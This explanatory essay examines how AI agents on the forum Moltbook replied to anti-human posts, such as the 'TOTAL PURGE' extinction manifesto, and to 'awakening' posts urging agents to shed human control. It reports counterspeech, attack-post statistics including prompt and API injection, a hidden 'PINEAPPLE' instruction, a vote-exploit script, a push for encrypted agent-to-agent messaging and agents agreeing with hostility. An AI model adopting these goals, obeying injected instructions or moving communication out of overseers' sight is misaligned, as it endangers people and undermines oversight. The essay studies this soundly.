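# How AI agents responded to anti-human posts by other agents

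## What did the anti-human posts say, and where could agents answer them?

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to act on their own. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it in late January 2026. Like Reddit, it has topic communities (called submolts), comment threads, and up and down votes. People can read it, but the site gives them no button for posting. Within days, some of its most widely reported posts urged agents to throw off human control, and one called for human extinction. Other agents' public replies form a large record of how language models respond to hostility toward humans when it comes, or seems to come, from another model.

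### How an agent gets to the forum

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. The owner installs it on a computer, connects it to a language model such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and talks to it through a messaging app. The agent gets new abilities from "skills", which are text files of instructions, sometimes with scripts attached.

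Moltbook is one such skill. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) described how agents join in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, published on 30 January. The owner sends the agent a link to a file called skill.md and asks it to follow the instructions. The agent downloads the file, registers an account through the site's programming interface and sends the owner a link, which the owner uses to claim the agent with a post on X. The skill file contains the commands for reading, posting, commenting and founding submolts. It also contains an instruction that keeps the agent coming back. If four or more hours have passed since its last visit, the agent is to fetch another file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and follow it.

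That instruction relies on OpenClaw's heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent without any message from its owner. OpenClaw's documentation gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour with some Anthropic log-ins. At each heartbeat, the software prompts the model to read a checklist and "follow it strictly". If nothing needs attention, the model returns a short acknowledgement, which the software discards. At the 30-minute default, an agent in late January went to Moltbook on about every eighth heartbeat. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) compared 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files and found that the site cut its own interval between visits to 30 minutes on 5 February.

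On a short visit, the agent checks the feed, may comment or write a post, and then stops. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, describes the same cycle of waking, browsing, deciding and going dormant. Agents can also vote, and *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) explains that votes determine which posts rank high enough for others to see. But until about 1 March, the checklist had no explicit step for upvoting or for checking replies to the agent's own posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents carried out what the checklist listed and largely ignored advice elsewhere in the files. So an agent that came across a hostile post in January could easily leave a comment, but had little prompting to return and argue.

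*From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* also cites a finding that the four-hour rhythm did not show up reliably in actual posting, and an owner could tell an agent to post at any moment.

What the agent writes on such a visit depends partly on its persona file, a plain text file that OpenClaw calls SOUL.md, which contains the agent's personality and standing instructions. According to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), the template includes principles such as "be genuinely helpful" and "have opinions". An owner can replace these with anything, including instructions to play a villain, and an agent with permission to write to the file can edit it too. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), reviewing earlier work on Moltbook, describes agents' behaviour as depending mainly on this file and only weakly on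 what other agents do. A post on Moltbook may therefore reflect the model's training, the agent's persona file or a direct order. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* guessed early on that owners' prompts ranged from "post about whatever you want" to text for the agent to paste word for word.

### What the posts said

An anti-human post here means one that expresses contempt for humans or calls for their removal, replacement or extinction. The best known is "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", by an agent named "evil". It had been posted by 31 January, when Awesome Capital's *Moltbook is new social media platform exclusively for AI* (2026) described it as one of the most popular posts on Moltbook.

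The manifesto opens with abuse. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* quotes it as saying, "Humans are a failure. Humans are made of rot and greed." It then complains that humans used AI "as slaves" and presents AIs as humanity's successors, in the wording that The Standard printed: "We are not tools. We are the new gods." The technology site nextpit counted four steps toward "total human extinction" in the post, which gives human greed, weakness and damage to the environment among its reasons. These ideas are familiar from science fiction, but the post states them so crudely that a reader can hardly mistake what it advocates, which makes it useful for studying how other agents respond.

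Several other posts from launch week drew at least as much attention and are harder to classify. In "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains", an agent named EnronEnjoyer urged agents to "break free from human control and forge our own destiny", as quoted in *Is the birth of Moltbook a seminal moment*, a newsletter from PauseAI, which campaigns against advanced AI development. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a study of the forum's first nine days, classes both this post and SlimeZone's "Awakening to Autonomy" as social engineering, meaning text that tries to talk its readers out of their safeguards. Posts like these call for separation from humans and an end to obedience, but not for anyone's death, and an agent could find them interesting without wishing humans harm.

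Zhang and colleagues cite "NUCLEAR WAR", a post by an agent named Cybercassi, as an example of a viral anti-human manifesto. But PauseAI, which is unlikely to play down such posts, summarised what appears to be the same post as an argument against other agents who thought nuclear war might bring about world domination. If that summary is right, the post shares those agents' hostile goal but objects to nuclear war as a way to achieve it.

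Some posts also used rebellion to sell something. One of the ten most upvoted posts that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, collected from before 1 February was titled "$SHIPYARD - We Did Not Come Here to Obey", and $SHIPYARD is a cryptocurrency token. Other posts were presented as jokes, such as "ROAST THE HUMANS: Machine-Only Comedy Night", which is on PauseAI's list of top posts. We learn much less about a model from a reply that laughs along with a comedy thread than from one that agrees with the manifesto.

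### How many there were

Zhang and colleagues ran a keyword search on all 137,485 posts in their archive, which covers 28 January to 5 February. They counted 646 posts (0.47%) as anti-human and 13,644 (9.92%) as pro-human, a ratio of about one to 21. They call the anti-human material marginal and "often satirical".

The keyword count is imprecise, as the researchers who ran it concede. It can include a post that quotes the manifesto to mock it and miss a hostile post with unusual vocabulary. Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, cite a risk assessment of 19,802 Moltbook posts by Riegler and Gautam that reported widespread anti-human sentiment. Jiang and colleagues, who had a language model label 44,376 posts after checking it against human annotators, put 6.71% in a class of manipulative rhetoric that includes anti-human appeals. But that class also includes love-bombing, fear appeals and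 demands for obedience, so the 6.71% doesn't measure hostility to humans alone. The 0.47% is the best available figure for that narrower category, though I would treat it as approximate.

Anti-human posts were rare, but they could draw a lot of attention. The manifesto alone received 2,966 comments in the archive, while an ordinary post averaged 3.8. That was close to 0.9% of all the comments agents left on the site in those nine days.

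### Moltbook since January

The conditions that produced these threads did not last long. On 8 February Moltbook limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that first-day activity per newcomer fell by 88%. Later that month the site began requiring agents to solve a mathematical puzzle before a post became visible to everyone, which was meant to keep humans out.

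Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook for an undisclosed price and hiring Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). OpenAI had hired Steinberger the month before, and a foundation now looks after OpenClaw. The Decoder quotes a Meta executive, Vishal Shah, on the value of a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners", so Meta's stated interest had little to do with manifestos. The Decoder also reported that existing customers could keep using the site "temporarily", but it was still running in late 2026. In early June it listed some 2.9 million registered agents, of which humans had verified about 207,000.

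*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) lists other sites where agents gather, including 4claw, an imageboard, and DiraBook, a social network. It is an open question whether any of them has had a thread comparable to the manifesto's, because the large counts of hostile posts that we have, from Zhang, Jiang, Zerhoudi and their colleagues, all cover Moltbook.

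### What it would mean for safety training to hold

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a vast sample of human writing. With only that training, it might well continue a manifesto in the same spirit. In safety training, developers then use people's ratings of its answers or a set of written principles to teach it to help users and to decline or oppose harmful requests. They mostly test this training in conversations with one person, the setting they built the product for. A tester plays the user and asks for something harmful, such as instructions for a weapon, and a grader marks whether the model complied. These tests are easy to repeat, and each gives the grader a definite request to judge. Testing a model among its peers takes several models and a long exchange, and the result may depend on which models take part.

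On a forum, an agent may not be answering a request. It fetches the manifesto while working through a checklist, and the manifesto's author has no authority over it. The agent can comment, vote or move on. Its training to oppose harm, which favours an objection, may also conflict with its training to be agreeable, which favours a friendly reply. Agreeableness was plainly present on Moltbook, where Zerhoudi and colleagues list a sycophantic tone among the traits that persisted through every change to the site's instructions. Jiang and colleagues argue for studying safety in whole populations of agents as well as in the outputs of single models, and threads like these are a good reason to do so.

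The claim that safety training "held" on Moltbook could mean any of three things. The most lenient is that agents did not endorse the anti-human posts. An agent passes this test if it disagrees, changes the subject, advertises a token or writes nothing. The relevant evidence is the share of replies that agree with a post or comply with it. A low share would be somewhat reassuring, but a spam bot with no safety training would also pass. Silence is especially hard to interpret because a record of comments does not show which agents saw a post and did not reply.

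A stricter test is whether agents objected. An objection may be an argument, ridicule, a warning or a refusal to engage, in which the agent declines to discuss the post and says why. Philosophical engagement is harder to classify, because the agent treats the hostile post as an idea worth discussing without clearly taking a side. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a weakness, because the agent fails to notice that interesting material can also be dangerous. One could reply that a model is doing its job when it discusses human extinction with a philosophy student, and that discussing it with another agent harms nobody. This reply is less convincing when the post is meant to recruit its readers. The number of objections a researcher counts depends on how they classify these philosophical replies.

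The hardest test to pass is restraint, which requires that the objections made a difference: votes pushed the post down, moderators removed it, its author softened or stopped, or later commenters turned against it. The result depends on the forum as well as the models. If comments don't affect the ranking and nobody moderates, agents could object in every comment and the post could still stay at the top of the page. Passing this test or the objection test would not be enough to credit safety training, because an owner can tell an agent to "defend humanity" in its persona file as easily as to "purge" it.

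## What did the agents that objected say?

An early New York Post story, which Awesome Capital reposted on 31 January, quoted the manifesto and some complaints about owners, but no reply that opposed them. The earliest dated report to quote objections appears to be Gwilliam (2026), *"Evil" AI bots plot "total human extinction" and the end of humanity*, which said on 2 February that several agents had "mocked or rejected" the post. Other outlets quoted a few more replies around the same time. Together they quoted fewer than ten phrases, from perhaps three or four agents, in a thread of nearly 3,000 comments.

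Journalists chose these examples, picking the funniest and starkest. They may also have had few comments to choose from. The Express Tribune described the discussion under the manifesto as "sparse", which suggests that its reporter looked before most of the comments arrived. The quotations also contain small copying errors. One agent's best-known phrase is "edgy teenager energy" in nextpit and "edgy teenage energy" in The Express Tribune.

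The objectors' words are known almost entirely through reporters. Zhang and colleagues sorted the replies in one archive into categories but quoted none of them. A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *moltbook data repository*, describes another archive, which contains all of Moltbook's posts and comments and was set up to be updated every few minutes. Readers can look for the exact wording in these archives.

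### Praise for humans

The fullest reply comes from an agent called profwhiskers. After the remark about teenagers, it asked, "HUMANS LITERALLY CREATED US??" According to We Got This Covered's *AI agents just launched their own social media platform*, it then listed things humans have given the world, including art, music, mathematics, poetry, domesticated cats ("iconic tbh"), the hand-built pyramids, and the Moon landings, achieved with computers weaker than today's phones. It also wrote that people who see a stranger in trouble often "RUN TOWARD THE DANGER to help". Gwilliam quotes an agent he doesn't name as saying that humans "literally walked so we could run", which is so close in tone to profwhiskers' reply that it may come from the same comment.

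These arguments aren't equally good. The appeal to creation is that AIs should be grateful to humans for creating them, and so should not turn on them. But gratitude is owed to particular people for something they did, so this gives an agent no reason to care about a person who had no part in building AI, and it doesn't show that humans matter in themselves. "Evil" had also already claimed that humans used AIs "as slaves", and an agent that believed this would hardly feel grateful. The line about walking and running is weaker still, because people usually say it of a pioneer whose time has passed, and an agent that saw AIs as humanity's successors could agree with it.

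Defending humans by listing their achievements is a different mistake, because it treats human worth as something to earn. Most people have never written a lasting poem or helped build a rocket. If accomplishments decided who deserved to live, a sufficiently accomplished machine would deserve it more than they do, which is close to what the manifesto's author believes.

The remark about running toward danger is the best of the three, because strangers who risk their lives for each other are direct evidence against the manifesto's claim that humans are "made of rot and greed". But even this argument relies on humans being good, and few people think it would be fine to kill the selfish ones. In the quoted arguments, no agent makes the simpler point that exterminating people is wrong whatever they have or haven't done.

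That may be too much to expect of a forum comment. The manifesto is mostly insults, and praise is a natural answer to an insult. But *Dialogues of Dissent* (2025), a study of hateful tweets and the replies to them, found that repliers almost never praised the group under attack, possibly because they thought it wouldn't work. They did attack the tweet's author, slightly more often when the tweet called for action against a group than when it only expressed contempt. By that standard, profwhiskers' jibe about teenagers was ordinary, but its list of human achievements was unusual. The list may reflect how language models write, since they readily produce lists and are trained on a great deal of writing that celebrates human achievement.

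Profwhiskers also wrote as an AI. It used "us" for AIs, accepting the manifesto's division of the world into AIs and humans, and disputed only how AIs should treat humans. Some agents did not keep the two groups separate. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook: After The First Weekend* describes a post in which an agent called the replacement of humans "scary" and then used "we" as if it were one of the humans.

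### Ridicule

The rest of profwhiskers' reply was mockery. Gwilliam quotes another agent whose whole reply was a joke that "evil" was "roleplaying as a terminator just to feel relevant." Both jokes imply that the manifesto is a pose, so nobody needs to refute it. That was a reasonable guess, given that the account was named "evil". In the New York Post story, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, made a similar point about the whole site, which he saw as a shared fiction where it would be hard to tell "real" posts from role-play.

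Ridicule suits this manifesto because its author claims to be one of "the new gods", and that claim is hard to keep up after someone has compared the author to a sulking teenager. Rebutting the manifesto would suggest that its argument deserved an answer.

But a joke gives no reason to reject extinction as a goal. An agent or person who took the manifesto seriously would learn from the joke only that someone else found the post embarrassing. It's also unclear whether the mocker dislikes the aim or just the melodrama. The fuller wording in The Express Tribune makes profwhiskers' view a little clearer, because the agent also called the post's teenage energy "concerning".

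One study offers weak evidence that ridicule is a poor tactic on Moltbook. *Echoes of Norms* (2026) examined how human bystanders in online communities responded to Civilbot, a chatbot that answers hateful comments. Of its eight styles of reply, statements in a negative, emotional tone did worst overall on measures such as quality and credibility, though they did relatively well on participants' willingness to join the discussion. The researchers attribute the poor ratings to people expecting a bot to stay objective, whereas they often value anger in a human who speaks up. The evidence is weak because the researchers call these comparisons exploratory, a joke is milder than a scolding, and the main audience on Moltbook was other agents.

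### Refusal to engage

We Got This Covered printed a reply from an agent it did not name. "I'm not going to engage with this post," the agent wrote, because the post called for "human extinction and genocide". The agent said it would not "support, amplify, or lend credibility to" such a call by treating it as a legitimate topic for discussion.

This is the only quoted reply whose reasoning doesn't depend on what humans are like. The agent expresses its moral judgment with the word "genocide" and assumes it needs no further defense. It argues that debating whether humanity should exist concedes that the question is open, and that each serious answer makes the next one seem more normal. Some of the other commenters were discussing the manifesto as philosophy, so the refusal was aimed at them as much as at "evil". At least one agent in the thread therefore drew the line between interesting and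 dangerous material that Zhang and colleagues found missing.

The agent posted its refusal in the thread, but even a reply like "I won't amplify this" adds to the comment count and gives passers-by one more reason to look. To deny the post attention, the agent could have downvoted it or moved on without replying. However, later readers might have taken its silence for indifference.

The wording of the reply on Moltbook resembles a chatbot's refusal of a user's request. Such refusals are usually short and say that the assistant can't or won't help. They sometimes give a reason and often end by offering something safer. The Moltbook reply also makes a plain first-person statement and gives a reason, in the same even tone. It doesn't apologize or offer an alternative, which makes sense because nobody had asked the agent for anything.

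The agent's refusal also achieved less than an assistant's refusal to give a user instructions for making a weapon, which completely withholds what the user asked for. The manifesto's author wanted attention and agreement, and by commenting, the agent gave the author attention while withholding agreement. "Amplify" and "lend credibility" would also be odd phrases in a private chat, where no third party is listening. They come from arguments about social media, and the agent seems to have adapted a refusal to a public setting, at least in its vocabulary.

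The public refusal may be a habit carried over from chat, where an assistant must reply to every message, so even a refusal takes the form of a message. On a forum, an agent can say nothing. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single comment, and the agent's owner may have influenced that comment. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* includes a sample set of cautious operating rules, one of which reads, "Do not engage with posts that seem provocative or adversarial." An agent with that rule might well produce the sentence that We Got This Covered printed, although an agent that followed the rule exactly would have posted nothing.

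Most agents that backed away probably did so without announcing it. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 148,000 agents over the forum's first month, found that agents tended to disengage when they met hostile content and seldom escalated. Agents that disengage leave no text for a reporter to quote, so many more may have backed away than the one whose refusal was published.

### Usefulness, loyalty and warnings

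Gwilliam also reports, without quoting them, that some agents called for cooperation and argued that progress comes from building with humans. One would expect this answer from a program whose job is to be helpful. But if AIs could one day make faster progress alone, the argument would no longer give them a reason to keep peace with humans. It is more persuasive now, while agents depend on people for electricity, hardware and most of their purpose.

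Other agents on the site appealed to usefulness more bluntly. Astral Codex Ten describes a group, including SenatorTommy and Casper, that was sick of talk about consciousness. They told the others that religion was a trap, that philosophy was a waste of time, and that agents should ship software instead, though Astral Codex Ten adds that most of them never built anything either. An agent with this attitude would object to the manifesto, but on the grounds that plotting is unproductive.

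None of the agents whose replies to the manifesto were published defended their own owners. The nearest case involves eudaemon_0, one of the forum's most prominent agents, which alarmed human readers when it campaigned for encrypted messages between agents. It insisted that it did not want secrecy, and Astral Codex Ten treats it as reassuring that the agent's own user had created the messaging app it favoured. That made the campaign look more like excessive loyalty than rebellion. But loyalty to one person is a narrow basis for objecting to an anti-human post, since an agent could be devoted to its owner and indifferent to everybody else. Agents' stories about their owners may also be untrue, since a large part of what agents recount on the site is made up, according to *moltbook data repository*.

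Warnings to other agents are also missing from the published replies. Zhang and colleagues count warnings and reports as defensive responses, and they found some under hostile posts, but they don't quote any. A warning would have to name a danger to the agents reading it, for instance that a post was trying to talk them out of their guidelines. The manifesto hardly needs such a warning. When agents did warn or complain, it tended to be about something more concrete. Feng and colleagues quote one complaining that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam", referring to a token-trading scheme that flooded the site in February.

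A warning may have to describe a threat in detail, which can help others carry it out. An agent called CircuitDreamer reported a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and attached working code that sent 50 votes at once. Zhang and colleagues note that other agents could have run the code directly.

### How the kinds compare with human counterspeech

Researchers call replies to online hate "counterspeech". *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a review of that research, classifies counterspeech by speaker, strategy, recipient and purpose. Profwhiskers' capitalised question is a "counter question" in this classification, a strategy people commonly use. The refusal is harder to classify because its author declined to respond to the post's content.

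The review also reports that counterspeech is more likely to change a hateful person's behaviour when it comes from someone in the same group who has many followers. Every objector on Moltbook belonged, at least nominally, to the group that "evil" was trying to rally. An AI that writes "HUMANS LITERALLY CREATED US??" undermines the manifesto's claim to represent AIs in general, which a human making the same point could not do. This effect may be the most useful thing about the objections, and it doesn't depend on the quality of their arguments.

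### Agents that agreed or made no sense

Gwilliam writes that a few replies to the manifesto "reportedly" praised it or came from agents that had been thinking along similar lines. nextpit likewise found that some replies agreed, while most were dismissive or incoherent. None of these reports quotes an agreeing reply, perhaps because those replies were too short or dull to print. Without the wording, readers can't tell whether they were endorsements, jokes or stock compliments.

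Spam probably explains many of the incoherent replies. Zhang and colleagues found that 51.2% of all comments on the site were exact duplicates, and one block of text about contemplation, which they attribute to an agent called botcrong, appeared 10,637 times. Astral Codex Ten describes an agent that pasted invitations to a new AI religion under hundreds of posts, and two others, named DonaldTrump and SamAltman, that did the same with a cryptocurrency advertisement and fake commands. A thread as busy as the manifesto's must have collected plenty of this spam, and the agents that posted it weren't really taking a position on the call for genocide.

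### Objections in other threads

"Evil" wrote a second popular post, "The Silicon Zoo", which Pollack reproduced in full in *Botwatch*. It describes Moltbook as a "digital cage" where humans watch agents for entertainment, calls for an end to "the Age of Meat", and tells agents to "Stop performing for the observers." A hostile agent could use that last line to answer the objectors, by dismissing anything kind they say about humans as a performance for the humans watching. Neither Pollack nor the New York Post printed any replies to the post, so whether an agent challenged this argument is unknown.

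The record of objections to the "awakening" posts is just as thin, although EnronEnjoyer's post had 3,457 comments in the archive and SlimeZone's had 1,533. Citing the achievements of the pyramid builders wouldn't answer an invitation to drop one's safeguards. An agent would have to explain why its guidelines were worth keeping, or why it should accept human control when it might prefer not to, and none of the published objections contains such an explanation.

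The most developed argument against hostility came from outside the forum. Someone asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for a message to the agents of Moltbook, and Astral Codex Ten printed the result. Grok called the agents' resentment "understandable" but argued that neither humans nor AIs can prove that the other has an inner life. It said both should therefore treat apparent suffering as real until someone shows otherwise, and that there is "No need for 'us vs them'".

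Unlike profwhiskers' list, this argument applies even to people who have never achieved anything, because it appeals to the capacity to suffer. Grok also took the agents' grievances seriously, which might help persuade a resentful reader. But the argument makes human safety depend on a puzzle about consciousness. An agent that felt sure humans were "biological error" could reject the premise, and one that thought its own suffering was worse could accept the premise and still feel justified. Grok also tried hard to be agreeable. It praised "even the edgier manifestos" as part of what made the site interesting, and it never said that calling for extinction was wrong.

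Agents came closest to disputing the charge of slavery in a thread about work. DialecticalBot had been promoting a form of Marxism for AIs, and another agent, ClaudeAlliance, proposed a strike on 1 March against the companies that sell access to models. Agents would have switched to open-source models for 24 hours while continuing to serve their users. Only two other agents had offered to join when Astral Codex Ten wrote about it. NullPointerFriend answered with a post titled "Against The Labor Frame", and Astral Codex Ten found most agents reluctant to think of themselves as workers.

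If agents aren't workers, the complaint that humans exploit them is much weaker. But a developer who trains a model to be a cheerful assistant will probably get one that denies being exploited, whether or not the denial is true. "Evil" could have cited the same post as proof of how well the training had worked.

Some agents wanted the right to refuse their owners' requests. *36,000 AI Agents Are Now Speedrunning Civilization* lists a thread titled "Can my human legally fire me for refusing unethical requests?" The agent that posted it seems to accept that it works for a human and to want an exception only for unethical orders, which makes the post less rebellious than the manifesto. Its position is close to that of the agent that would not discuss the manifesto. Safety training is supposed to make agents refuse unethical requests from their owners, as the first agent did, and from other agents,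 as the second did.

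## How often did agents object rather than agree, debate or ignore?

The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who sorted agents' responses to "attack posts" in Moltbook's first nine days. They classed 7.5% of the responses as defensive, 4.9% as compliant and 17.0% as philosophical engagement. If those categories don't overlap, the other 70.6% fit none of them. On these figures, agents objected to attack posts about one and a half times as often as they complied, and engaged philosophically more than twice as often as they objected.

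These percentages may not hold for calls for human extinction, because few of the attack posts called for it.

### What counts as an attack post

Besides the posts, Zhang and colleagues' archive contains 345,580 comments and covers 27,269 agents. They used pattern matching to search it for seven kinds of attack: prompt injection (text that tries to override an agent's instructions), API injection (presumably text designed to make an agent send commands to another program), social engineering, hidden instructions, manipulation, data exfiltration (getting private information out of an agent) and anti-human rhetoric. The search flagged 15,915 items, 61.5% of them for API injection, 31.9% for social engineering and 3.7% for prompt injection. The other four kinds, including anti-human rhetoric, together made up 2.9%, or fewer than 500 items.

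So anti-human rhetoric, as the detector defined it, was at most about 3% of the attacks. The real share is uncertain because the labels are loose. Zhang and colleagues also list "NUCLEAR WAR", their example of a viral anti-human manifesto, as social engineering. Some other posts with that label, such as EnronEnjoyer's about breaking free from human chains, express similar ideas. Their separate keyword search found 646 anti-human posts, more than the attack detector can have flagged as anti-human rhetoric.

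Still, most of the flagged items had nothing to do with the future of humanity. One was CircuitDreamer's report on the flaw in Moltbook's voting system. Another was a post in the security submolt with a hidden instruction to reply with "PINEAPPLE" and a username, apparently to find out which agents would obey.

Pooling all these posts matters because agents can't respond to each kind in the same way. A block of commands, for example, leaves little to discuss philosophically. If 61.5% of the responses were to API injection, matching its share of the attacks, and none of those were philosophical, then the overall philosophical rate of 17.0% would mean that about 44% of the remaining responses were philosophical. Both assumptions are guesses, and the second is extreme, but they show how far the pooled average could be from the rate for a post like the manifesto.

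### What the reply categories leave out

Zhang and colleagues' category of defensive responses covers warnings and reports, so it is narrower than objection. Profwhiskers' praise of humans and the joke about "evil" playing a terminator don't clearly fit it. The paper gives no rules for sorting replies, so readers can't tell whether ridicule was counted as defensive or neutral. If it was counted as neutral, the 7.5% figure understates how often agents objected.

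Compliance has a clear meaning when a post asks for something an agent can do in a comment, such as writing "PINEAPPLE". But no agent can carry out human extinction in a comment, so only a reply that endorsed the manifesto would count as complying with it. The 4.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how many agents agreed with anti-human posts, and could be too high or too low.

Some of the philosophical engagement may have been spam. Zhang and colleagues used keywords to detect most of their other categories, and if they did the same here, botcrong's text about contemplation could have been counted. Copies of it made up 3.1% of all comments in the archive. If they were equally common under attack posts, this one agent's text would account for nearly a fifth of the 17.0%.

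The percentages also count comments, not agents, and the ten most active agents wrote 164,648 of the archive's comments, or 48%. Three of the ten, EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan, wrote 19% of all comments, and each also wrote one of the "awakening" posts that Zhang and colleagues class as social engineering. Some of the responses to attacks may therefore have come from other attackers. The share of agents that objected at least once would be better evidence of how language models behave, but Zhang and colleagues don't give it.

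### An estimate for the manifesto thread

Zhang and colleagues also say that 17% of the responses to the manifesto treated it as a legitimate philosophical position. This is probably the pooled figure again rather than a separate measurement of that thread, since they give no count of replies and no defensive or compliant share for it. They also describe the figure inconsistently. In their discussion, agents engage philosophically with 17% of "attack content", which would be a share of posts, not replies. On their conference poster, it is 17% of "responses to attacks". The simplest explanation is that they made one measurement and described it loosely.

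The table applies the pooled rates to the 2,966 comments on the manifesto. This only illustrates scale, because no one has published a breakdown of their content.

| Kind of response | Pooled share | Comments, if the share held for the manifesto |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 7.5% | about 222 |
| Compliant | 4.9% | about 145 |
| Philosophical engagement | 17.0% | about 504 |
| Everything else | 70.6% | about 2,094 |

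If the estimate is even roughly right, reporters quoted only a tiny part of the opposition, and the thread also contained well over a hundred replies on the other side. The true numbers probably differ, because the manifesto is blunter than most attack posts, which might have provoked more objections. It also offers more to philosophise about than a block of commands does.

Even the total number of comments is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues collected 345,580 comments, but the average numbers per post they report imply about 550,000. They probably took thread sizes from the counter that Moltbook displays, and their archive may hold only part of each long thread. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a similar gap in their collection, where the counter on one post showed 99,463 comments but their crawler had retrieved 25,786. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) gathered 2.2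 million comments from the site's first 12 days, more than six times as many as Zhang and colleagues, although their collection covers three more days of a fast-growing site. If the missing comments differed from the archived ones, the response rates could be wrong for that reason alone.

### Replies that took no side, and agents that never replied

As the number of duplicates suggests, a large share of comments on Moltbook had little to do with the posts above them. For *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026) had a language model read 463 replies from 85 threads, and it marked 48.4% as off-topic spam, advertisements or deleted comments. The share was 4.7% on PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board where humans post. Two people who checked a sample thought the model had wrongly dismissed some relevant Moltbook replies, so the true Moltbook share is probably a little lower.

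The neutral 70.6% is therefore weak evidence that agents were indifferent to attacks. An agent that pastes the same advertisement under every post hasn't considered the manifesto and chosen to stay neutral. A fairer comparison would leave such comments out, which would raise the shares of defensive, compliant and philosophical replies. If half of all responses were junk counted as neutral, 15% of the rest would be defensive and about 10% compliant, with the ratio between the two unchanged.

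Agents that saw a hostile post and said nothing are harder to count. The archive lists 149 agents on the site on 30 January and more than 27,000 on 5 February, so the great majority arrived after "evil" had posted the manifesto and had little chance to comment on it. Nobody knows how many of them came across it. Even if each of its 2,966 comments had come from a different agent, only 11% of the agents in the archive would have commented.

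Posts of all kinds often went unanswered on Moltbook, and 55.1% of those in the same archive received no comments. Agents probably ignored some hostile posts deliberately, as Feng and colleagues' findings suggest, but the archive can't show how many.

### The ratio of pro-human to anti-human posts

Zhang and colleagues report a ratio of 21 pro-human posts to every anti-human one, but this is less specific than a measure of how often agents sided with humans when others attacked them.

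The ratio comes from a keyword search for ten themes, including governance, religion, and pro-human and anti-human content. The paper's appendices don't list the keywords, so readers can't tell from the paper what qualified a post as pro-human. A list that included "my human" or "help humans" would pick up thousands of agents introducing themselves as somebody's assistant. Moltbook's own instructions may have encouraged this wording, and these agents weren't defending humanity against anyone. Nearly 90% of posts matched neither the pro-human nor the anti-human keywords.

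The 21 to one ratio also counts only posts, so it leaves out comments such as Profwhiskers' defence of humans. It would have been the same even if every agent in the manifesto's thread had supported extinction.

Studies of the site's general mood have the same limitation. Brach and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier over the posts in their collection and found 66.6% neutral, 19.5% positive and 13.9% negative. A second classifier identified anger as the main emotion in only 63 posts, and curiosity in 10.4% of posts. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) also found that most writing was neutral, and that positive feeling appeared mainly in greetings and offers of help. Both results suggest that open hostility was unusual on Moltbook, but they don't show how agents responded to it.

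A different way of counting reverses the ratio. In *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) searched over a million posts for sentences that generalised about humans, such as claims about what humans are or can't do. They had a language model decide what each sentence said about people. Among the 5,248 sentences that judged humans' competence, morality, friendliness or autonomy, 73% were negative and 16% positive.

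In most of the negative sentences, agents complained about human competence, saying that humans are slow, forgetful or unable to check what agents do. That is very different from wanting humans dead. The method also leaves out much of the friendly material, because a sentence like "my human fixed my memory file today" isn't about humans in general. Both ratios can be correct if agents spoke warmly of the people they worked for and dismissively of the species. But an agent that thinks poorly of human judgment might object to the manifesto less than the 21-to-one ratio would lead us to expect.

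Xu and colleagues also found agents that agreed with hostile posts. In one example, an agent described human supervision as a leash and a security weakness, and two commenters endorsed making agents less dependent on human attention. The researchers collected only supportive comments on such posts, so their examples show that some agents agreed but not how often.

One small attempt to measure the spread of contempt tracked insults such as "meatbags". Of 36 posts that used these words and received comments, 11 had at least one comment that also used them, and five of those commenters had not used them before. That is a fairly high rate of repetition, but the sample is small, and an agent may repeat an insult to mock it.

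### Why an argument classifier found almost no conflict

Zerhoudi and colleagues found a much lower rate of opposition of any kind. They found that 64.55% of comments had no argumentative relation to the messages they answered, 34.18% were inferences (one message supported the other), 1.26% were rephrasings, and 0.01% were conflicts. At that rate, their 319,092 pairs of a post and its first comment would include about 32 disagreements.

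If this were right, the objections to the manifesto would be extremely unusual. The estimated 222 defensive replies in that thread alone would be several times the number of conflicts expected in 319,092 pairs from the whole site.

However, this figure depends on how a program classified the messages. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a version of RoBERTa, a language model that researchers can train to sort text into categories, to assign each pair of messages to one of the four relations. Ruiz-Dolz and others had trained this version in 2021 on arguments from public debates and social media. It therefore learned what counts as conflict from human debates, in which a speaker typically makes a claim and an opponent contradicts it.

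Agents often object without stating a counter-argument. "I'm not going to engage with this post" doesn't contradict the manifesto, so a program looking for counter-arguments could reasonably find no relation between the two. Profwhiskers' "HUMANS LITERALLY CREATED US??" is a rebuttal only if the reader supplies the unstated premise that one shouldn't destroy one's creators. Sarcasm is hard to classify for the same reason. Language models also tend to soften disagreement. A comment that thanks the author for a fascinating question, restates the author's view and then disagrees in its last sentence contains support, rephrasing and conflict, but the program can assign only one label. Zerhoudi and colleagues don't report how accurate the program was on comments written by agents.

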